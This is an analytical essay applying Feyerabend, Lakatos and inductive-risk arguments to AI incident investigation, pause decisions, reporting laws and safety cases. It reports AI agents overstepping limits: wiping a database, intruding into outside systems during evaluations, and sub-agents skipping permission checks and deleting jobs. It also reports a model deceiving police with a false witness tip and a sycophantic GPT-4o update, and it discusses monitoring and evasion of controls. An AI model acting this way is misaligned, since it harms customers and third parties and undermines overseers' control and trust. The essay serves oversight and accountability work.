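Feyerabend wrote about physics, and this section applies his argument for proliferation to incident investigations. Suppose the company blames a wrong label for the wiped database. An unwelcome rival explanation is that the agent pays less attention to limits the longer it works. The logs already record the time of every command, but nobody has a reason to compare those times until someone proposes this explanation.

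Investigators might find 40 other unauthorised attempts to delete live data, all blocked by the safeguards. If 10% of all the agent's delete commands come in the last tenth of a session, and session length has nothing to do with the failures, about four of the 40 attempts should come then. If 15 do, the wrong label is probably not the whole explanation, because chance alone would produce that many in fewer than one in 100,000 such searches. The baseline has to be all delete commands, because the agent may normally leave its cleaning up until the end.

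The argument for proliferation supports developing the unwelcome explanation until it makes a prediction like this one, but it does not settle who should do the work. Lakatos, in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, mentions that Newton worked out Descartes's theory of planetary motion in more detail to show that it contradicted Kepler's laws. An opponent of a theory can therefore develop it well, but Newton had a reason to make the theory precise because he wanted to expose its faults. A company that has publicly blamed a label may prefer to leave the rival explanation vague and untested. This is a good reason to assign the rival to other people and give them the same logs and the same ability to run replays.

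Separate investigators would also guard against a habit that Feyerabend criticised in Thomas Kuhn's account of science. Kuhn held that during long periods of "normal science", researchers work within one framework, and a failure to solve a problem reflects on the researcher, not the framework. Feyerabend joked that this also describes safebreakers, who blame the practitioner rather than the tools. A company with only one team may likewise come to treat "user error" as the default explanation for any failure.

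Critics who are sure that the agent disregards limits should likewise want the label explanation developed carefully, because a vague version is too easy to dismiss.

Pursuing many rival explanations makes a false confirmation more likely, which matters more in an incident review than in physics. If investigators test 20 false explanations and each has a 5% chance of seeming confirmed, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will. They should therefore write down each prediction before testing it and check any apparent success against incidents they have not yet examined. A company with limited staff also has to start with the rivals that are reasonably plausible or would be most serious if true, although Feyerabend saw no need to suppress even the most outlandish idea.

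### Galileo's tower

Rival theories can also expose assumptions in the description of what happened. Opponents of Copernicus argued that the earth must stand still, since a stone dropped from a tower lands at its foot. They reasoned that if the earth turned, the tower would move east while the stone was in the air. At the latitude of Pisa, the ground would travel about a kilometre in the three seconds a stone takes to fall 45 metres, so the stone should land far to the west of the tower.

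Galileo did not dispute where the stone landed. In *Against Method*, Feyerabend traces the error to the description "the stone falls straight down", which people took as a plain report of what they saw. The description contains what he calls a natural interpretation, an idea so closely tied to an observation that people hardly notice it. Here, the idea was that people can see all the motion there is.

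Galileo replaced it with the idea that people cannot see motion they share with an object. If the earth turns, the stone, the tower and the observer all move east together, and the observer sees only the fall. Galileo compared this to an artist drawing on a ship sailing from Venice to the eastern Mediterranean. The pen makes small strokes on the paper, but relative to the sea it traces one long line with tiny wiggles. On this interpretation, the observer would see the same fall whether or not the earth moves, so the falling stone gives no reason to prefer either view.

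This makes Duhem's problem harder, because his schema lists the auxiliary assumptions as separate premises. Feyerabend points out in *Consolations for the Specialist* that auxiliary theories can also "infect the observation language itself". An assumption may then be part of "not O", the statement of what went wrong. An investigator who checks A1 to A6 in turn will miss it because it is not on the list.

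Feyerabend's example also suggests a remedy. The two sides disagreed about whether the stone really fell straight down, but they agreed that it landed at the foot of the tower. That shared description let them keep arguing about the same event. It contained assumptions too, but neither side disputed them.

### Descriptions that already contain an explanation

The most common natural interpretation in AI incident summaries is probably "the model believed". The phrase treats the model's written reasoning as a report of a belief and usually implies that the belief caused the action. Anthropic's first account of its models' intrusions in July 2026 relied on this reading, which the company later withdrew. Feyerabend did not discuss software, but his advice to look for theory inside an observation applies to other common phrases.

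| Phrase in a summary | What it assumes | Description both sides could accept |
|---|---|---|
| "The model believed it was in a simulation" | Its reasoning reported a belief, and the belief guided its actions | Its written reasoning called the environment simulated in a stated share of actions |
| "The agent ignored the warning" | The agent registered the warning | The warning was in the agent's input three commands before the deletion |
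| "The customer allowed the deletion" | Permission for test copies covered a live database with a test label | The customer allowed deletion of test copies, and this live database had a test label |
| "The agent deleted the database" | The log is accurate, and nobody else had the agent's credentials | The hosting company received a delete command with the agent's credentials, and the tables were missing a minute later |

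Neither a company nor its critics should say what a model believed until they have evidence for it, whether the claim is "the model believed it was in a simulation" or "the model knew its target was real".

A customer deciding whether to trust an agent needs to know why it acted, so a summary without interpretation would not be very useful. Words such as "believed" can also be reasonable once replays show that the stated belief affected the action. The summary should therefore describe the event first, then give the interpretation separately, with its evidence and the name of whoever proposed it.

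### The dispute with Lakatos over time limits

*Against Method* began as Feyerabend's half of a joint book with his friend Lakatos. In 1970, Lakatos suggested that Feyerabend write down his "strange ideas" so that Lakatos could reply to them. Lakatos died in February 1974 without completing his half. Feyerabend later explained that the book's best-known phrase, "anything goes", was what a horrified rationalist would exclaim after looking closely at the history of science, not a principle he held himself.

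Lakatos and Feyerabend disagreed about whether Lakatos's standards could guide anyone. Lakatos judged a research programme by whether its changes were progressive or degenerating. Feyerabend replied in *Consolations for the Specialist* that without a time limit, this test never requires a scientist to abandon a programme, because a bad period may come just before a long advance. If a limit is set, a supporter can always ask why scientists shouldn't wait a little longer. Lakatos could hardly object, since he had argued against abandoning theories too soon. Feyerabend concluded that the standards were a "verbal ornament".

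Lakatos replied that appraising a programme is different from advising scientists what to do. He thought scientists could stay with a degenerating programme even after a rival had overtaken it, but that the scores of both should always be public. He also thought that journal editors should refuse to publish papers that merely defended a degenerating programme, and that foundations should refuse to fund such work.

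The reply shows that Lakatos's standards are not empty, because a public score can embarrass a programme's supporters and influence other people's decisions. But it leaves editors and foundations to decide when to stop publishing and funding the programme's work. In a 1987 preface to *Against Method*, Feyerabend called Lakatos's theory of rationality very interesting but still did not think it had succeeded.

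A company with a doubtful safety claim faces the same question of timing. It could announce that it will withdraw the claim unless its explanation passes a stated test by a certain date. Feyerabend would be right that the date is somewhat arbitrary. This matters less for a company than for a science, because the company can restore a claim it withdrew too early, whereas a customer may never recover deleted data.

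### Tenacity does not justify exposing users to risk

Larry Laudan's *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) weakens Feyerabend's case against fixed rules by distinguishing between accepting a theory, which means treating it as true, and pursuing it, which means working on it. A scientist can reasonably pursue a new theory that is solving problems quickly while accepting an older one with a better overall record. Feyerabend's examples of scientists who kept working on apparently refuted theories are therefore weaker evidence against scientific method than they seem. Many of those scientists may have broken only a rule about acceptance, and some may not have broken any rule.

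The distinction also limits how far tenacity can justify relying on a safety claim, although applying it to products goes beyond what Laudan and Feyerabend wrote. Feyerabend's reasons for tenacity support further investigation fairly well. The claim may need refining, the report may be mistaken, and the methods for finding out why a model acted are immature, as optics was in Galileo's time. But these reasons don't make customers' data any safer. A company that leaves its agent running unchanged is treating the claim as true, so it needs evidence that the claim is true, not just that it is worth studying.

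Feyerabend's values support this limit. In *Consolations for the Specialist*, he ranks the happiness and full development of individual people above the values of institutions. In *Against Method*, he argues that scientific institutions should be under public control and that people should be free to examine and accept what science offers them. A customer who has not heard about the wiped database cannot freely accept the risk of another. The company can keep testing its claim on copies of databases, where a wrong explanation wastes only the investigators' time.

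## Acting before the cause is known

While investigators work out why a database disappeared, the company has to decide whether to keep running the agent that may have wiped it. It has to base that decision on its current estimate of how likely its safety claim is to be true. The company can think the claim is probably true and still switch the agent off rather than rely on it, just as a homeowner can be nearly certain that the house won't burn down this year and still buy fire insurance.

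### How much evidence is enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that how much evidence a hypothesis needs depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. No evidence proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. In Rudner's example, we would want more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

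Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses instead of accepting or rejecting them. The people who have to act should then weigh those probabilities against how bad each mistake would be in their own case. One of his examples is the hypothesis that a polio vaccine contains no active virus. Someone who plans to inject children needs more confidence in it than someone who plans to inject animals, so a single verdict wouldn't suit them both, though they can use the same probability.

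Jeffrey's division of labour suits an incident review. If investigators report a probability of 0.84 that the agent respects limits, a customer with good backups can keep using the agent while a customer without them stops. Investigators who don't make the final decision also have less reason to adjust the probability to get the outcome they want.

Rudner had anticipated this reply, and argued that a scientist who states a probability has still accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability has that value. This objection is not very damaging, because investigators can report a range and show their inputs. Heather Douglas raised a more serious one in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She pointed out that scientists make risky choices long before they calculate a probability, including how to classify their observations. Pathologists examined the same rat liver slides from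 a study of the toxic chemical dioxin three times between 1978 and 1990, and disagreed about which slides showed cancer. Calling borderline cases cancerous tends to overstate the danger and calling them harmless tends to understate it, which affects every probability later calculated from the counts.

Reviewers of AI incidents make the same kind of choice when they decide whether deleting a live database labelled "test" was "unauthorised". They can preserve much of Jeffrey's division of labour by reporting the result under each classification. But they can't do this for every small judgement in a long investigation, so whoever decides whether to pause the agent should know which way the reviewers lean.

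### The threshold for a pause

Let p be the probability that the claim is false, C the cost of a pause, and L the expected loss from relying on the claim if it is false. Suppose that a pause prevents the whole loss. Continuing then has an expected cost of p × L, and pausing costs C, so the company should pause when:

p > C / L

If a pause costs 1 and relying on a false claim costs 50, the threshold is 1/50, or 2%.

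In the invented case, the claim had a probability of 0.84 after investigators found the wrong label and applied Bayes' rule. The 0.16 chance that the claim is false gives continuing an expected loss of 0.16 × 50, or 8, compared with 1 for a pause, so the company should pause even though the claim is probably true.

With these figures, continuing already had an expected loss of 5 before the report arrived, because the company gave its claim a probability of 0.9. By the same rule, the company should never have relied on the claim without some other protection. Perhaps 50 is too high because most customers have backups, or perhaps 0.9 was too little confidence to justify selling the product. The company should settle this before any incident, because afterwards it will be tempted to decide that the loss is small.

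The rule also shows which evidence could change the decision. On the day of the report, the claim had a probability of 0.40, and checking the label would move it to either 0.84 or 0.04. Both are below the 0.98 needed to continue, so the company has no reason to wait for the label check before pausing. If the check raises the probability to 0.84, ending the pause would require further evidence that is about nine times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Suppose an agent that disregards limits would delete the database in 5% of faithful, independent replays, and an agent that respects them never would. About 43 replays without a deletion would provide that evidence.

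People may also disagree about the threshold because they stand to lose different things. The company loses revenue during a pause, while its customers lose most of the data if the claim is false. If the company would bear only a tenth of the loss, its threshold is 20%, so it would keep the agent running at 16%. A contract or a regulator could make the company count its customers' losses too.

### Measures short of a full pause

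A company can often reduce the risk without withdrawing the product. Suppose requiring a person to approve every delete command costs 0.1 and prevents 90% of the loss.

| Chance the claim is false | Continue | Require approval | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (day of the report) | 30 | 3.1 | 1 |
| 0.16 (label found wrong) | 8 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.105 | 1 |

With these costs, the company should pause fully on the first day and switch to approvals once it learns that the label was wrong, although approvals are then only slightly better than a full pause. It should drop the approvals only when the chance that the claim is false falls below about 0.2%.

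The best early measures work under every explanation that is still plausible. For example, the hosting company can refuse all delete commands from the agent, which works whether the agent misread a label, overlooked a warning or disregarded a limit. An audit of customers' labels helps only if labels were the problem.

Anthropic says it began reviewing transcripts on 23 July 2026 and halted all cyber evaluations the same day, after finding some in which Claude *may* have reached the internet. It identified the three intrusions the next day and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. It took much longer to establish why the models had acted as they did, and the company's first public answer was wrong. The early halt was still a good decision, because it did not depend on knowing the cause.

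The longer restrictions covered less work. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models but halted internal ones only briefly while it strengthened its defences. Anthropic had resumed most of the paused work under new safeguards by the start of September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

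### The cost of false alarms

A low threshold produces many unnecessary pauses. If a company pauses whenever the chance of a false claim is exactly 2%, the claim will be true in 49 of every 50 cases, so the company will often look overcautious afterwards even if it follows the rule correctly. At this threshold the policy only breaks even, because the 50 pauses together do as much harm as the one loss they prevent.

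The calculation treats every pause as equally harmful, but repeated pauses may do more harm. Customers might move to a competitor with weaker safeguards, or stop reporting odd behaviour because they could lose a tool they need. Someone could also file a false report to disrupt the service. Pausing an evaluation has a different drawback, since the developer learns less about its model in the meantime.

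False alarms also weaken partial measures. A person asked to approve 200 harmless deletions a day will probably stop reading the requests. If approvals prevent only half of the loss instead of 90%, the total expected loss with approvals rises from 0.9 to 4.1 at a 0.16 chance that the claim is false, and a full pause becomes the better choice. Requiring approval only for commands that affect live data would reduce the number of requests, but it depends on the data being labeled correctly.

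### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers warned that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and completed the rollout on 25 April.

The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April as a stopgap. The next day it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. OpenAI called the decision to launch a mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

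The good results were weaker evidence than they looked. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases was specifically for sycophancy, and people often like flattery, so a sycophantic model could do well in user trials. The testers' impression was imprecise, but it was one of the few signs that could distinguish a sycophantic model from a good one. Waiting would also have done little harm, because the existing version still worked.

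After withdrawing the update, OpenAI tentatively suggested that several changes had combined to cause the problem. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI could restore the old version without knowing whether this explanation was right. It has since committed to blocking launches over concerns about behaviour that it cannot measure precisely, even when user trials look good. This will delay some harmless updates, but a delay is usually easier to reverse than a bad launch to hundreds of millions of people.

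### Cruise and the question of who struck first

A company also has to decide what to tell others while its own account is incomplete. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her too, then dragged her about 20 feet.

CNN describes the investigation that Cruise later commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Cruise's staff did not know about the dragging at first, and concentrated on correcting news stories that wrongly implied their car had struck the woman first. Cruise did not update its statements to the press after people at the company learned about the dragging. Its officials tried to play the full video in meetings with regulators, but technical problems kept the regulators from seeing all of it clearly, and the officials did not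 point out what it showed. The law firm blamed a "myopic focus" on clearing Cruise of the first impact.

The order of the collisions mattered to the claim that Cruise's car had not caused the accident, but had little bearing on whether the car behaved safely after a collision. When Cruise recalled the software in its 950 cars that November, it explained that the software could mistake such a collision for a side impact and make the car try to pull over instead of staying where it was. The explanation of how the accident began was true, but it had drawn attention away from this separate fault.

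California suspended Cruise's permits after learning about the dragging. Cruise then stopped testing across the United States, its chief executive resigned, and it laid off nearly a quarter of its staff. Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that employees had lied to regulators, but in November 2024 Cruise admitted to the US Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The next month, General Motors said it would stop funding the robotaxi business and merge Cruise's work into its own driver-assistance programme. It cited the time and money needed to expand in a competitive market, so the accident was not the only reason.

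Cruise could have avoided much of this without knowing why the car moved. It needed to say that the car had dragged the woman and that engineers were still looking for the cause.

### What reporting laws require while the cause is uncertain

Legislators have had to decide how sure a company must be before it reports an incident. The table compares two European and two American sets of rules.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | If information is incomplete |
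|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A causal link between the system and a serious incident, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one | Immediately, and at most 15 days after awareness; 10 days for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | An incomplete first report, then a full one |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | A known or reasonably likely link between the model and serious harm | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | A first report, updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that |
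| California, SB 53 | "Discovering" a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An amended report |
| New York, RAISE Act | Determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learning enough for a "reasonable belief" that it has | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An amended report |

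Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name. In the European Commission's *Article 73*, the 15-day limit runs from when the provider or, in some cases, the deployer (the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the serious incident. Two law firms describe the start of this period differently. Taylor Wessing (2025) says the deadlines begin once a provider knows of a potentially serious incident and has established at least a reasonable likelihood that its system caused it. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* counts the 15 days from awareness of the incident alone. The words "in any event" in Article 73 favour Latham & Watkins' reading. But the act defines a serious incident partly by what the AI system led to, so a company could argue that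 it was not aware of one until it suspected that the system was the cause.

The act requires less certainty when the harm is worse, as Rudner would have recommended. A provider usually has to report a serious incident once it finds a link to its system at least reasonably likely, but if someone has died, it has to report as soon as it suspects one. Article 73 also restricts repairs before the provider tells the authorities. Until then, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause. Withdrawing an agent's access to live data would probably comply, but retraining the only copy of the model would not.

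The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers of the most capable general-purpose models can meet the act's separate duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay", which has applied since August 2025. Article 73 will probably cover few systems for now, because an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

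California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* notes. The statute, which CounselStack reproduces, requires a company to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of "discovering" it. This wording leaves some room for delay, because a company could say that it had discovered strange behaviour but not yet a critical safety incident. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a report must include the nature and date of the incident, and a company can usually supply both before it knows the cause.

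New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the text in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), a developer's 72 hours to report an incident start when it has facts that support a reasonable belief that one occurred, even if it has not reached a conclusion. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises companies to check whether the 72 hours have started while they are still investigating, and to record when they learned each relevant fact. A large developer that fails to report an incident can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

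But the American laws cover very few incidents. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the act defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This kind can occur without injury but is the hardest to recognise within 72 hours, because investigators may need weeks of replays to tell deception from error.

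A wiped database would almost never qualify as a reportable incident in California or New York. In Europe, a coding agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, but the code of practice could apply if the model is capable enough and the deletion seriously harmed property. The European rules require a link between the AI system and the harm, which is a narrower question than the one the company's investigators are trying to answer. If the agent sent the delete command, a wrong label would not by itself excuse the company from reporting.

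Early reports are useful to a regulator only if companies are willing to send them. Wei and Heim found that in other dangerous industries, few reporting systems try both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible, because people who fear a fine are less likely to report voluntarily. They consider the US Aviation Safety Reporting System the best model for voluntary reports. NASA runs it for the aviation regulator, and can promise anonymity and some protection from liability because it doesn't regulate airlines itself. New York uses fines but exempts incident reports from its public-records law. The exemption may make companies more candid, but it also keeps customers from seeing the reports.

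### The false tip to Philadelphia police

An incident without serious harm can still show how slowly a company detects and reports problems. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The tip went to spam, and the police say they found no sign of a breach in their systems.

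Anthropic said its instructions had banned logins, new accounts, purchases, personal data and destructive submissions, but not using forms in general. This helps explain why the model used the form, but not why it claimed to be a possible witness. The incident is therefore weak evidence against a claim that the model follows explicit instructions, and better evidence against a claim that it does not deceive outsiders.

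Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after it happened. It shut down the automated process and added a check to later tests, then told the police on 7 October, nine days after the discovery. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* quotes the police department calling the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. Nearly all of that delay was in detection, so deciding faster whom to notify would have shortened it only slightly. Still, in July Anthropic had taken no more than four days from first suspecting a problem to notify the organisations its models had attacked.

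None of the American definitions seems to cover the tip, since nobody was hurt and the model did not deceive Anthropic to evade its controls. If they had covered it, a nine-day delay would have met California's deadline but missed New York's. The delay affected more than the police. According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, Anthropic told the State Department that a test model had submitted 19 visa applications through a public form in August and one in May. The department processed none of them.

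The White House responded in October through its new Super Intelligence Force, which demanded that AI companies report and remedy security incidents. President Trump had announced the force on 4 October, and CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* names Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as its head. AI companies had signed a voluntary safety accord a week before the announcement, but the force said that notification was "not optional". RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, a Polish news report, says that the demand covers every security breach and that the force will not tolerate late reports. The demand therefore reaches much further than the state laws, but RMF24 adds that the statement specifies no penalties, and UA.News notes that no method of checking compliance has been given.

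Anthropic said in its own report on 9 October that the newly discovered incidents had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the earlier intrusions. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the company has nevertheless turned off Claude's internet access in all internal testing until it confirms that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour. This prevents Claude from submitting forms to real websites, whether its instructions or its own judgement caused the behaviour, but Anthropic also learns less about how its models behave on the live web. The condition for restoring access is vague, since "reliably" could mean catching half of such actions or 99% of them. Anthropic could plant a form submission in each batch of tests and publish the detection rate before it reconnects the models.

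## Revising the claim and the argument behind it

A pause or an extra approval step protects customers for a while. Once investigators have learned what they can about the wiped database, the company still has to decide whether it can keep making its safety claim to customers and, if not, how to change it. It can combine any of the choices below except the first and the last.

| Choice | When it is justified | Example from the wiped database |
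|---|---|---|
| Keep the claim and record why | The evidence rules out a violation, or the claim has enough support even with the violation counted | The hosting company's records show that a former employee's script sent the delete command |
| Lower the stated confidence | The report weakens the evidence, but nobody knows enough about the cause to improve the claim | "Fewer than 1 in 100,000" at 80% confidence instead of 95% |
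| Narrow the conditions | Investigators have tested the cause, and customers can check whether the new condition holds | The claim covers only databases whose live or test status the hosting company has confirmed |
| Add a monitored assumption | The claim depends on something that can change after release and that someone can measure | No more than one label in 20 is wrong, according to a monthly sample |
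| Withdraw the claim | The claim is false, or the evidence is too weak for any version that customers could use | The company stops saying that the agent respects limits |

A company that keeps its claim should still file the report, along with its reason for setting the report aside, so that it can be weighed together with later reports.

If nobody can resolve the report, the company can reasonably lower its stated confidence, or it can stay at 95% and raise the ceiling on the violation rate. If it counts the report as a violation, its 300,000 sessions support a ceiling of about 1.6 violations per 100,000 sessions. Customers will probably find a higher ceiling easier to understand than a lower confidence level.

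Narrowing the claim is the easiest choice to misuse, because the new condition may have no justification beyond excluding one incident. It also shifts work to customers. If the claim covers only databases with correct labels, each customer has to check the labels, and the customers with wrong labels are the ones who can't do that reliably.

An assumption is useful only if someone monitors whether it holds. Anthropic described an incident in its August 2026 Risk Report, one of a series on the catastrophic risks its models might pose. According to a security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start sub-agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic thinks the sub-agent meant to delete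 only its own jobs, but it cannot confirm this because it was not monitoring that employee's agents. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the bypass, but its monitoring still does not cover all employees. Any claim about its internal agents therefore assumes that the unmonitored ones behave like the monitored ones.

The company can withdraw a claim without proof that it is false, because the company needs evidence for what it claims. It can also withdraw only part of the claim. In the invented case, it could keep a failure rate and drop the words "because the agent respects the limits users set".

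### Recording the report as a defeater

Engineers usually draw a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top, supporting claims below it and evidence at the bottom. One report can raise different defeaters at several points. Suppose the label on the wiped database was wrong, and the company's pre-release tests had used only correctly labelled databases.

| Part of the safety case | Defeater | Kind | Status |
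|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised deletions occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 sessions | With one violation, 300,000 sessions are too few to support this at 95% | Undercutting | Open until the company has more sessions or states a higher rate |
| The agent respects limits | The agent may have recognised the limit and deleted the data anyway | Rebutting | Open until investigators have run enough replays |
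| Tests showed that the agent respects limits | The tests never included a wrong label | Undercutting | Confirmed |
| Permission checks stop unauthorised deletions | The check let this deletion through | Rebutting | Confirmed |

The wrong label partly excuses the agent, but it does not excuse the permission check or the tests.

Methods differ in how they treat a defeater that stays open. In eliminative argumentation, which John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed at Carnegie Mellon University, engineers list the reasons to doubt a claim and try to eliminate each one. They write the result as a count, so 3|4 means they have eliminated three doubts out of four. The fourth stays on the record as residual doubt. This keeps open defeaters visible, but the count depends on how people list the doubts. The company has eliminated none of the four doubts in the table, so its count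 is 0|4. If it added six trivial doubts and eliminated them all, its count would be 6|10, but it would have learned nothing about the wiped database.

Assurance 2.0, a method from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, puts more emphasis on how much each doubt, or "defeater", matters. Engineers can refute a defeater with a separate argument and evidence, or they can revise the safety case. They can also accept it as a residual risk if they judge it small enough, both alone and together with the other accepted risks. An open question about the exact timing of a log entry might qualify. Whether the agent overrides limits it has recognised is too serious a question to accept while customers connect the agent to live data, so the company can't keep the claim while that question is open.

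Critics also have a duty to state the reasons and assumptions behind a challenge. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) cites the Assurance 2.0 literature for the view that nobody can properly evaluate a challenge without them. "The agent is dangerous" therefore becomes a defeater only when the critic adds a reason, such as "the permission check relies on labels, and one label in 20 is wrong."

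Gohar and colleagues found that engineers record defeaters inconsistently, so later reviewers cannot tell why someone raised or dismissed one. They reviewed 46 papers, drew up 16 criteria for a good record, and arranged the criteria on a card under six questions. A shortened card for the permission check might look like this.

| Question | What the card records | Entry for the wiped database |
|---|---|---|
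| What? | How someone found the defeater, and what triggered it | A customer complained that the agent had wiped a live database |
| When? | The system's version and stage of life | The version in use that day, after release |
| Who? | The people involved and their expertise | Two safety reviewers and a database engineer from the hosting company |
| Where? | The affected component and conditions | The permission check, for any live database with a test label |
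| Why? | The reasons, assumptions, severity and counter-arguments | The check relies on labels, and customers without backups lose their data for good |
| How? | The remedy and its limits, the remaining risk, and what would reopen the question | A person must approve deletions from any database in recent use; a live database that is rarely used could still slip through; reopen if the agent tries to delete correctly labelled live data |

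The last row is the most useful when another report arrives, because it lists which new facts would matter. The card also keeps the arguments reviewers rejected, so a later team can see whether a new report gives one of them new support. There is little evidence yet that the cards improve decisions. Gohar and colleagues tried them on two case studies and left user testing for later.

### Fixing in advance what the next report must show

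UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires companies to attach measurements called safety performance indicators to their safety cases. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that each indicator is linked to a particular claim and compares a measured quantity with a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the company has to review that claim.

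Lagging indicators count things that have already gone wrong, such as crashes. Leading indicators count early signs of trouble, such as a backup system switching on unexpectedly. Under the standard, lagging indicators alone are not enough, because the first warning might then be a death.

To choose its indicators, the invented company first needs a revised claim. The original one was:

"The agent deletes data without permission in fewer than 1 in 100,000 sessions, because it respects the limits users set."

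A defensible replacement is:

"The agent deletes data without the customer's authorisation, however the data is labelled, in fewer than 2 in 100,000 sessions. This applies where a person must approve any deletion from a recently used database. We have 95% confidence in this limit, based on 300,000 sessions with one violation, and we estimate that our monitoring detects 90% of violations. We make no claim about why the agent deletes data or leaves it alone."

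The new rate allows for missed violations. With 90% detection, the 300,000 sessions count as 270,000, so the upper bound is 4.74/270,000, or 1.76 in 100,000. The revised claim leaves out the agent's disposition, because a probability of 0.84 that it respects limits is too low to advertise. The 300,000 sessions took place before the approval step existed, so they probably overstate the rate under the new arrangement. But an agent that is refused approval might look for another way to delete the data, so the company should also count the new sessions separately.

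The company can then publish thresholds such as these.

| Indicator | Kind | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed unauthorised deletions | Lagging | A second one before session 350,000 | Withdraw the stated rate |
| Blocked attempts to delete live databases | Leading | More than 10 of the next 20 involve correct labels | Give up the explanation that wrong labels are the main cause, and remove access to live data |
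| Deletions planted to test the monitoring | Check on the other indicators | Monitoring catches fewer than 80% | Stop citing quiet sessions as evidence |

The first threshold follows from the same formula as the bound. With two violations, the 95% limit is 6.30 expected failures, and 6.30/(0.9 × 0.00002) is about 350,000 sessions. The third threshold is the lowest detection rate at which one violation in 300,000 sessions still supports the claimed rate, about 79%.

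The second threshold tests the company's own explanation. If wrong labels cause 80% of the attempts, the chance that more than 10 of 20 will involve correct labels is only about 0.06%. If labels have nothing to do with the attempts, about 19 of the 20 should involve correct ones. The company will therefore rarely give up a true explanation by chance, and it has committed to the threshold before seeing the result.

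Ratiu and colleagues take a crossed threshold to mean that the linked claim is false, and warn that a claim can also be false when no indicator has crossed its threshold. The first point is too simple for ambiguous reports, because Duhem's problem applies to indicators as well: a faulty log can push a count over its threshold. It is safer to let a crossed threshold trigger a planned response while investigators check the measurement. For a fleet of vehicles, responses could range from driving more slowly to taking every vehicle off the road.

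They also propose meta-indicators, which test whether the other indicators work. One tracks losses that no lower-level indicator preceded. If another customer loses a database and none of the company's leading indicators changed beforehand, the company has been measuring the wrong things.

A dynamic safety case connects the indicators to the argument and keeps both up to date while the system is in use. Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed the idea in 2015. When the share of wrong labels rises above one in 20, for example, the case marks every claim that depends on a lower share. UL 4600 requires companies to tie indicator data to the product version that produced it, so a dynamic case can mark the old evidence for review when the company retrains its model.

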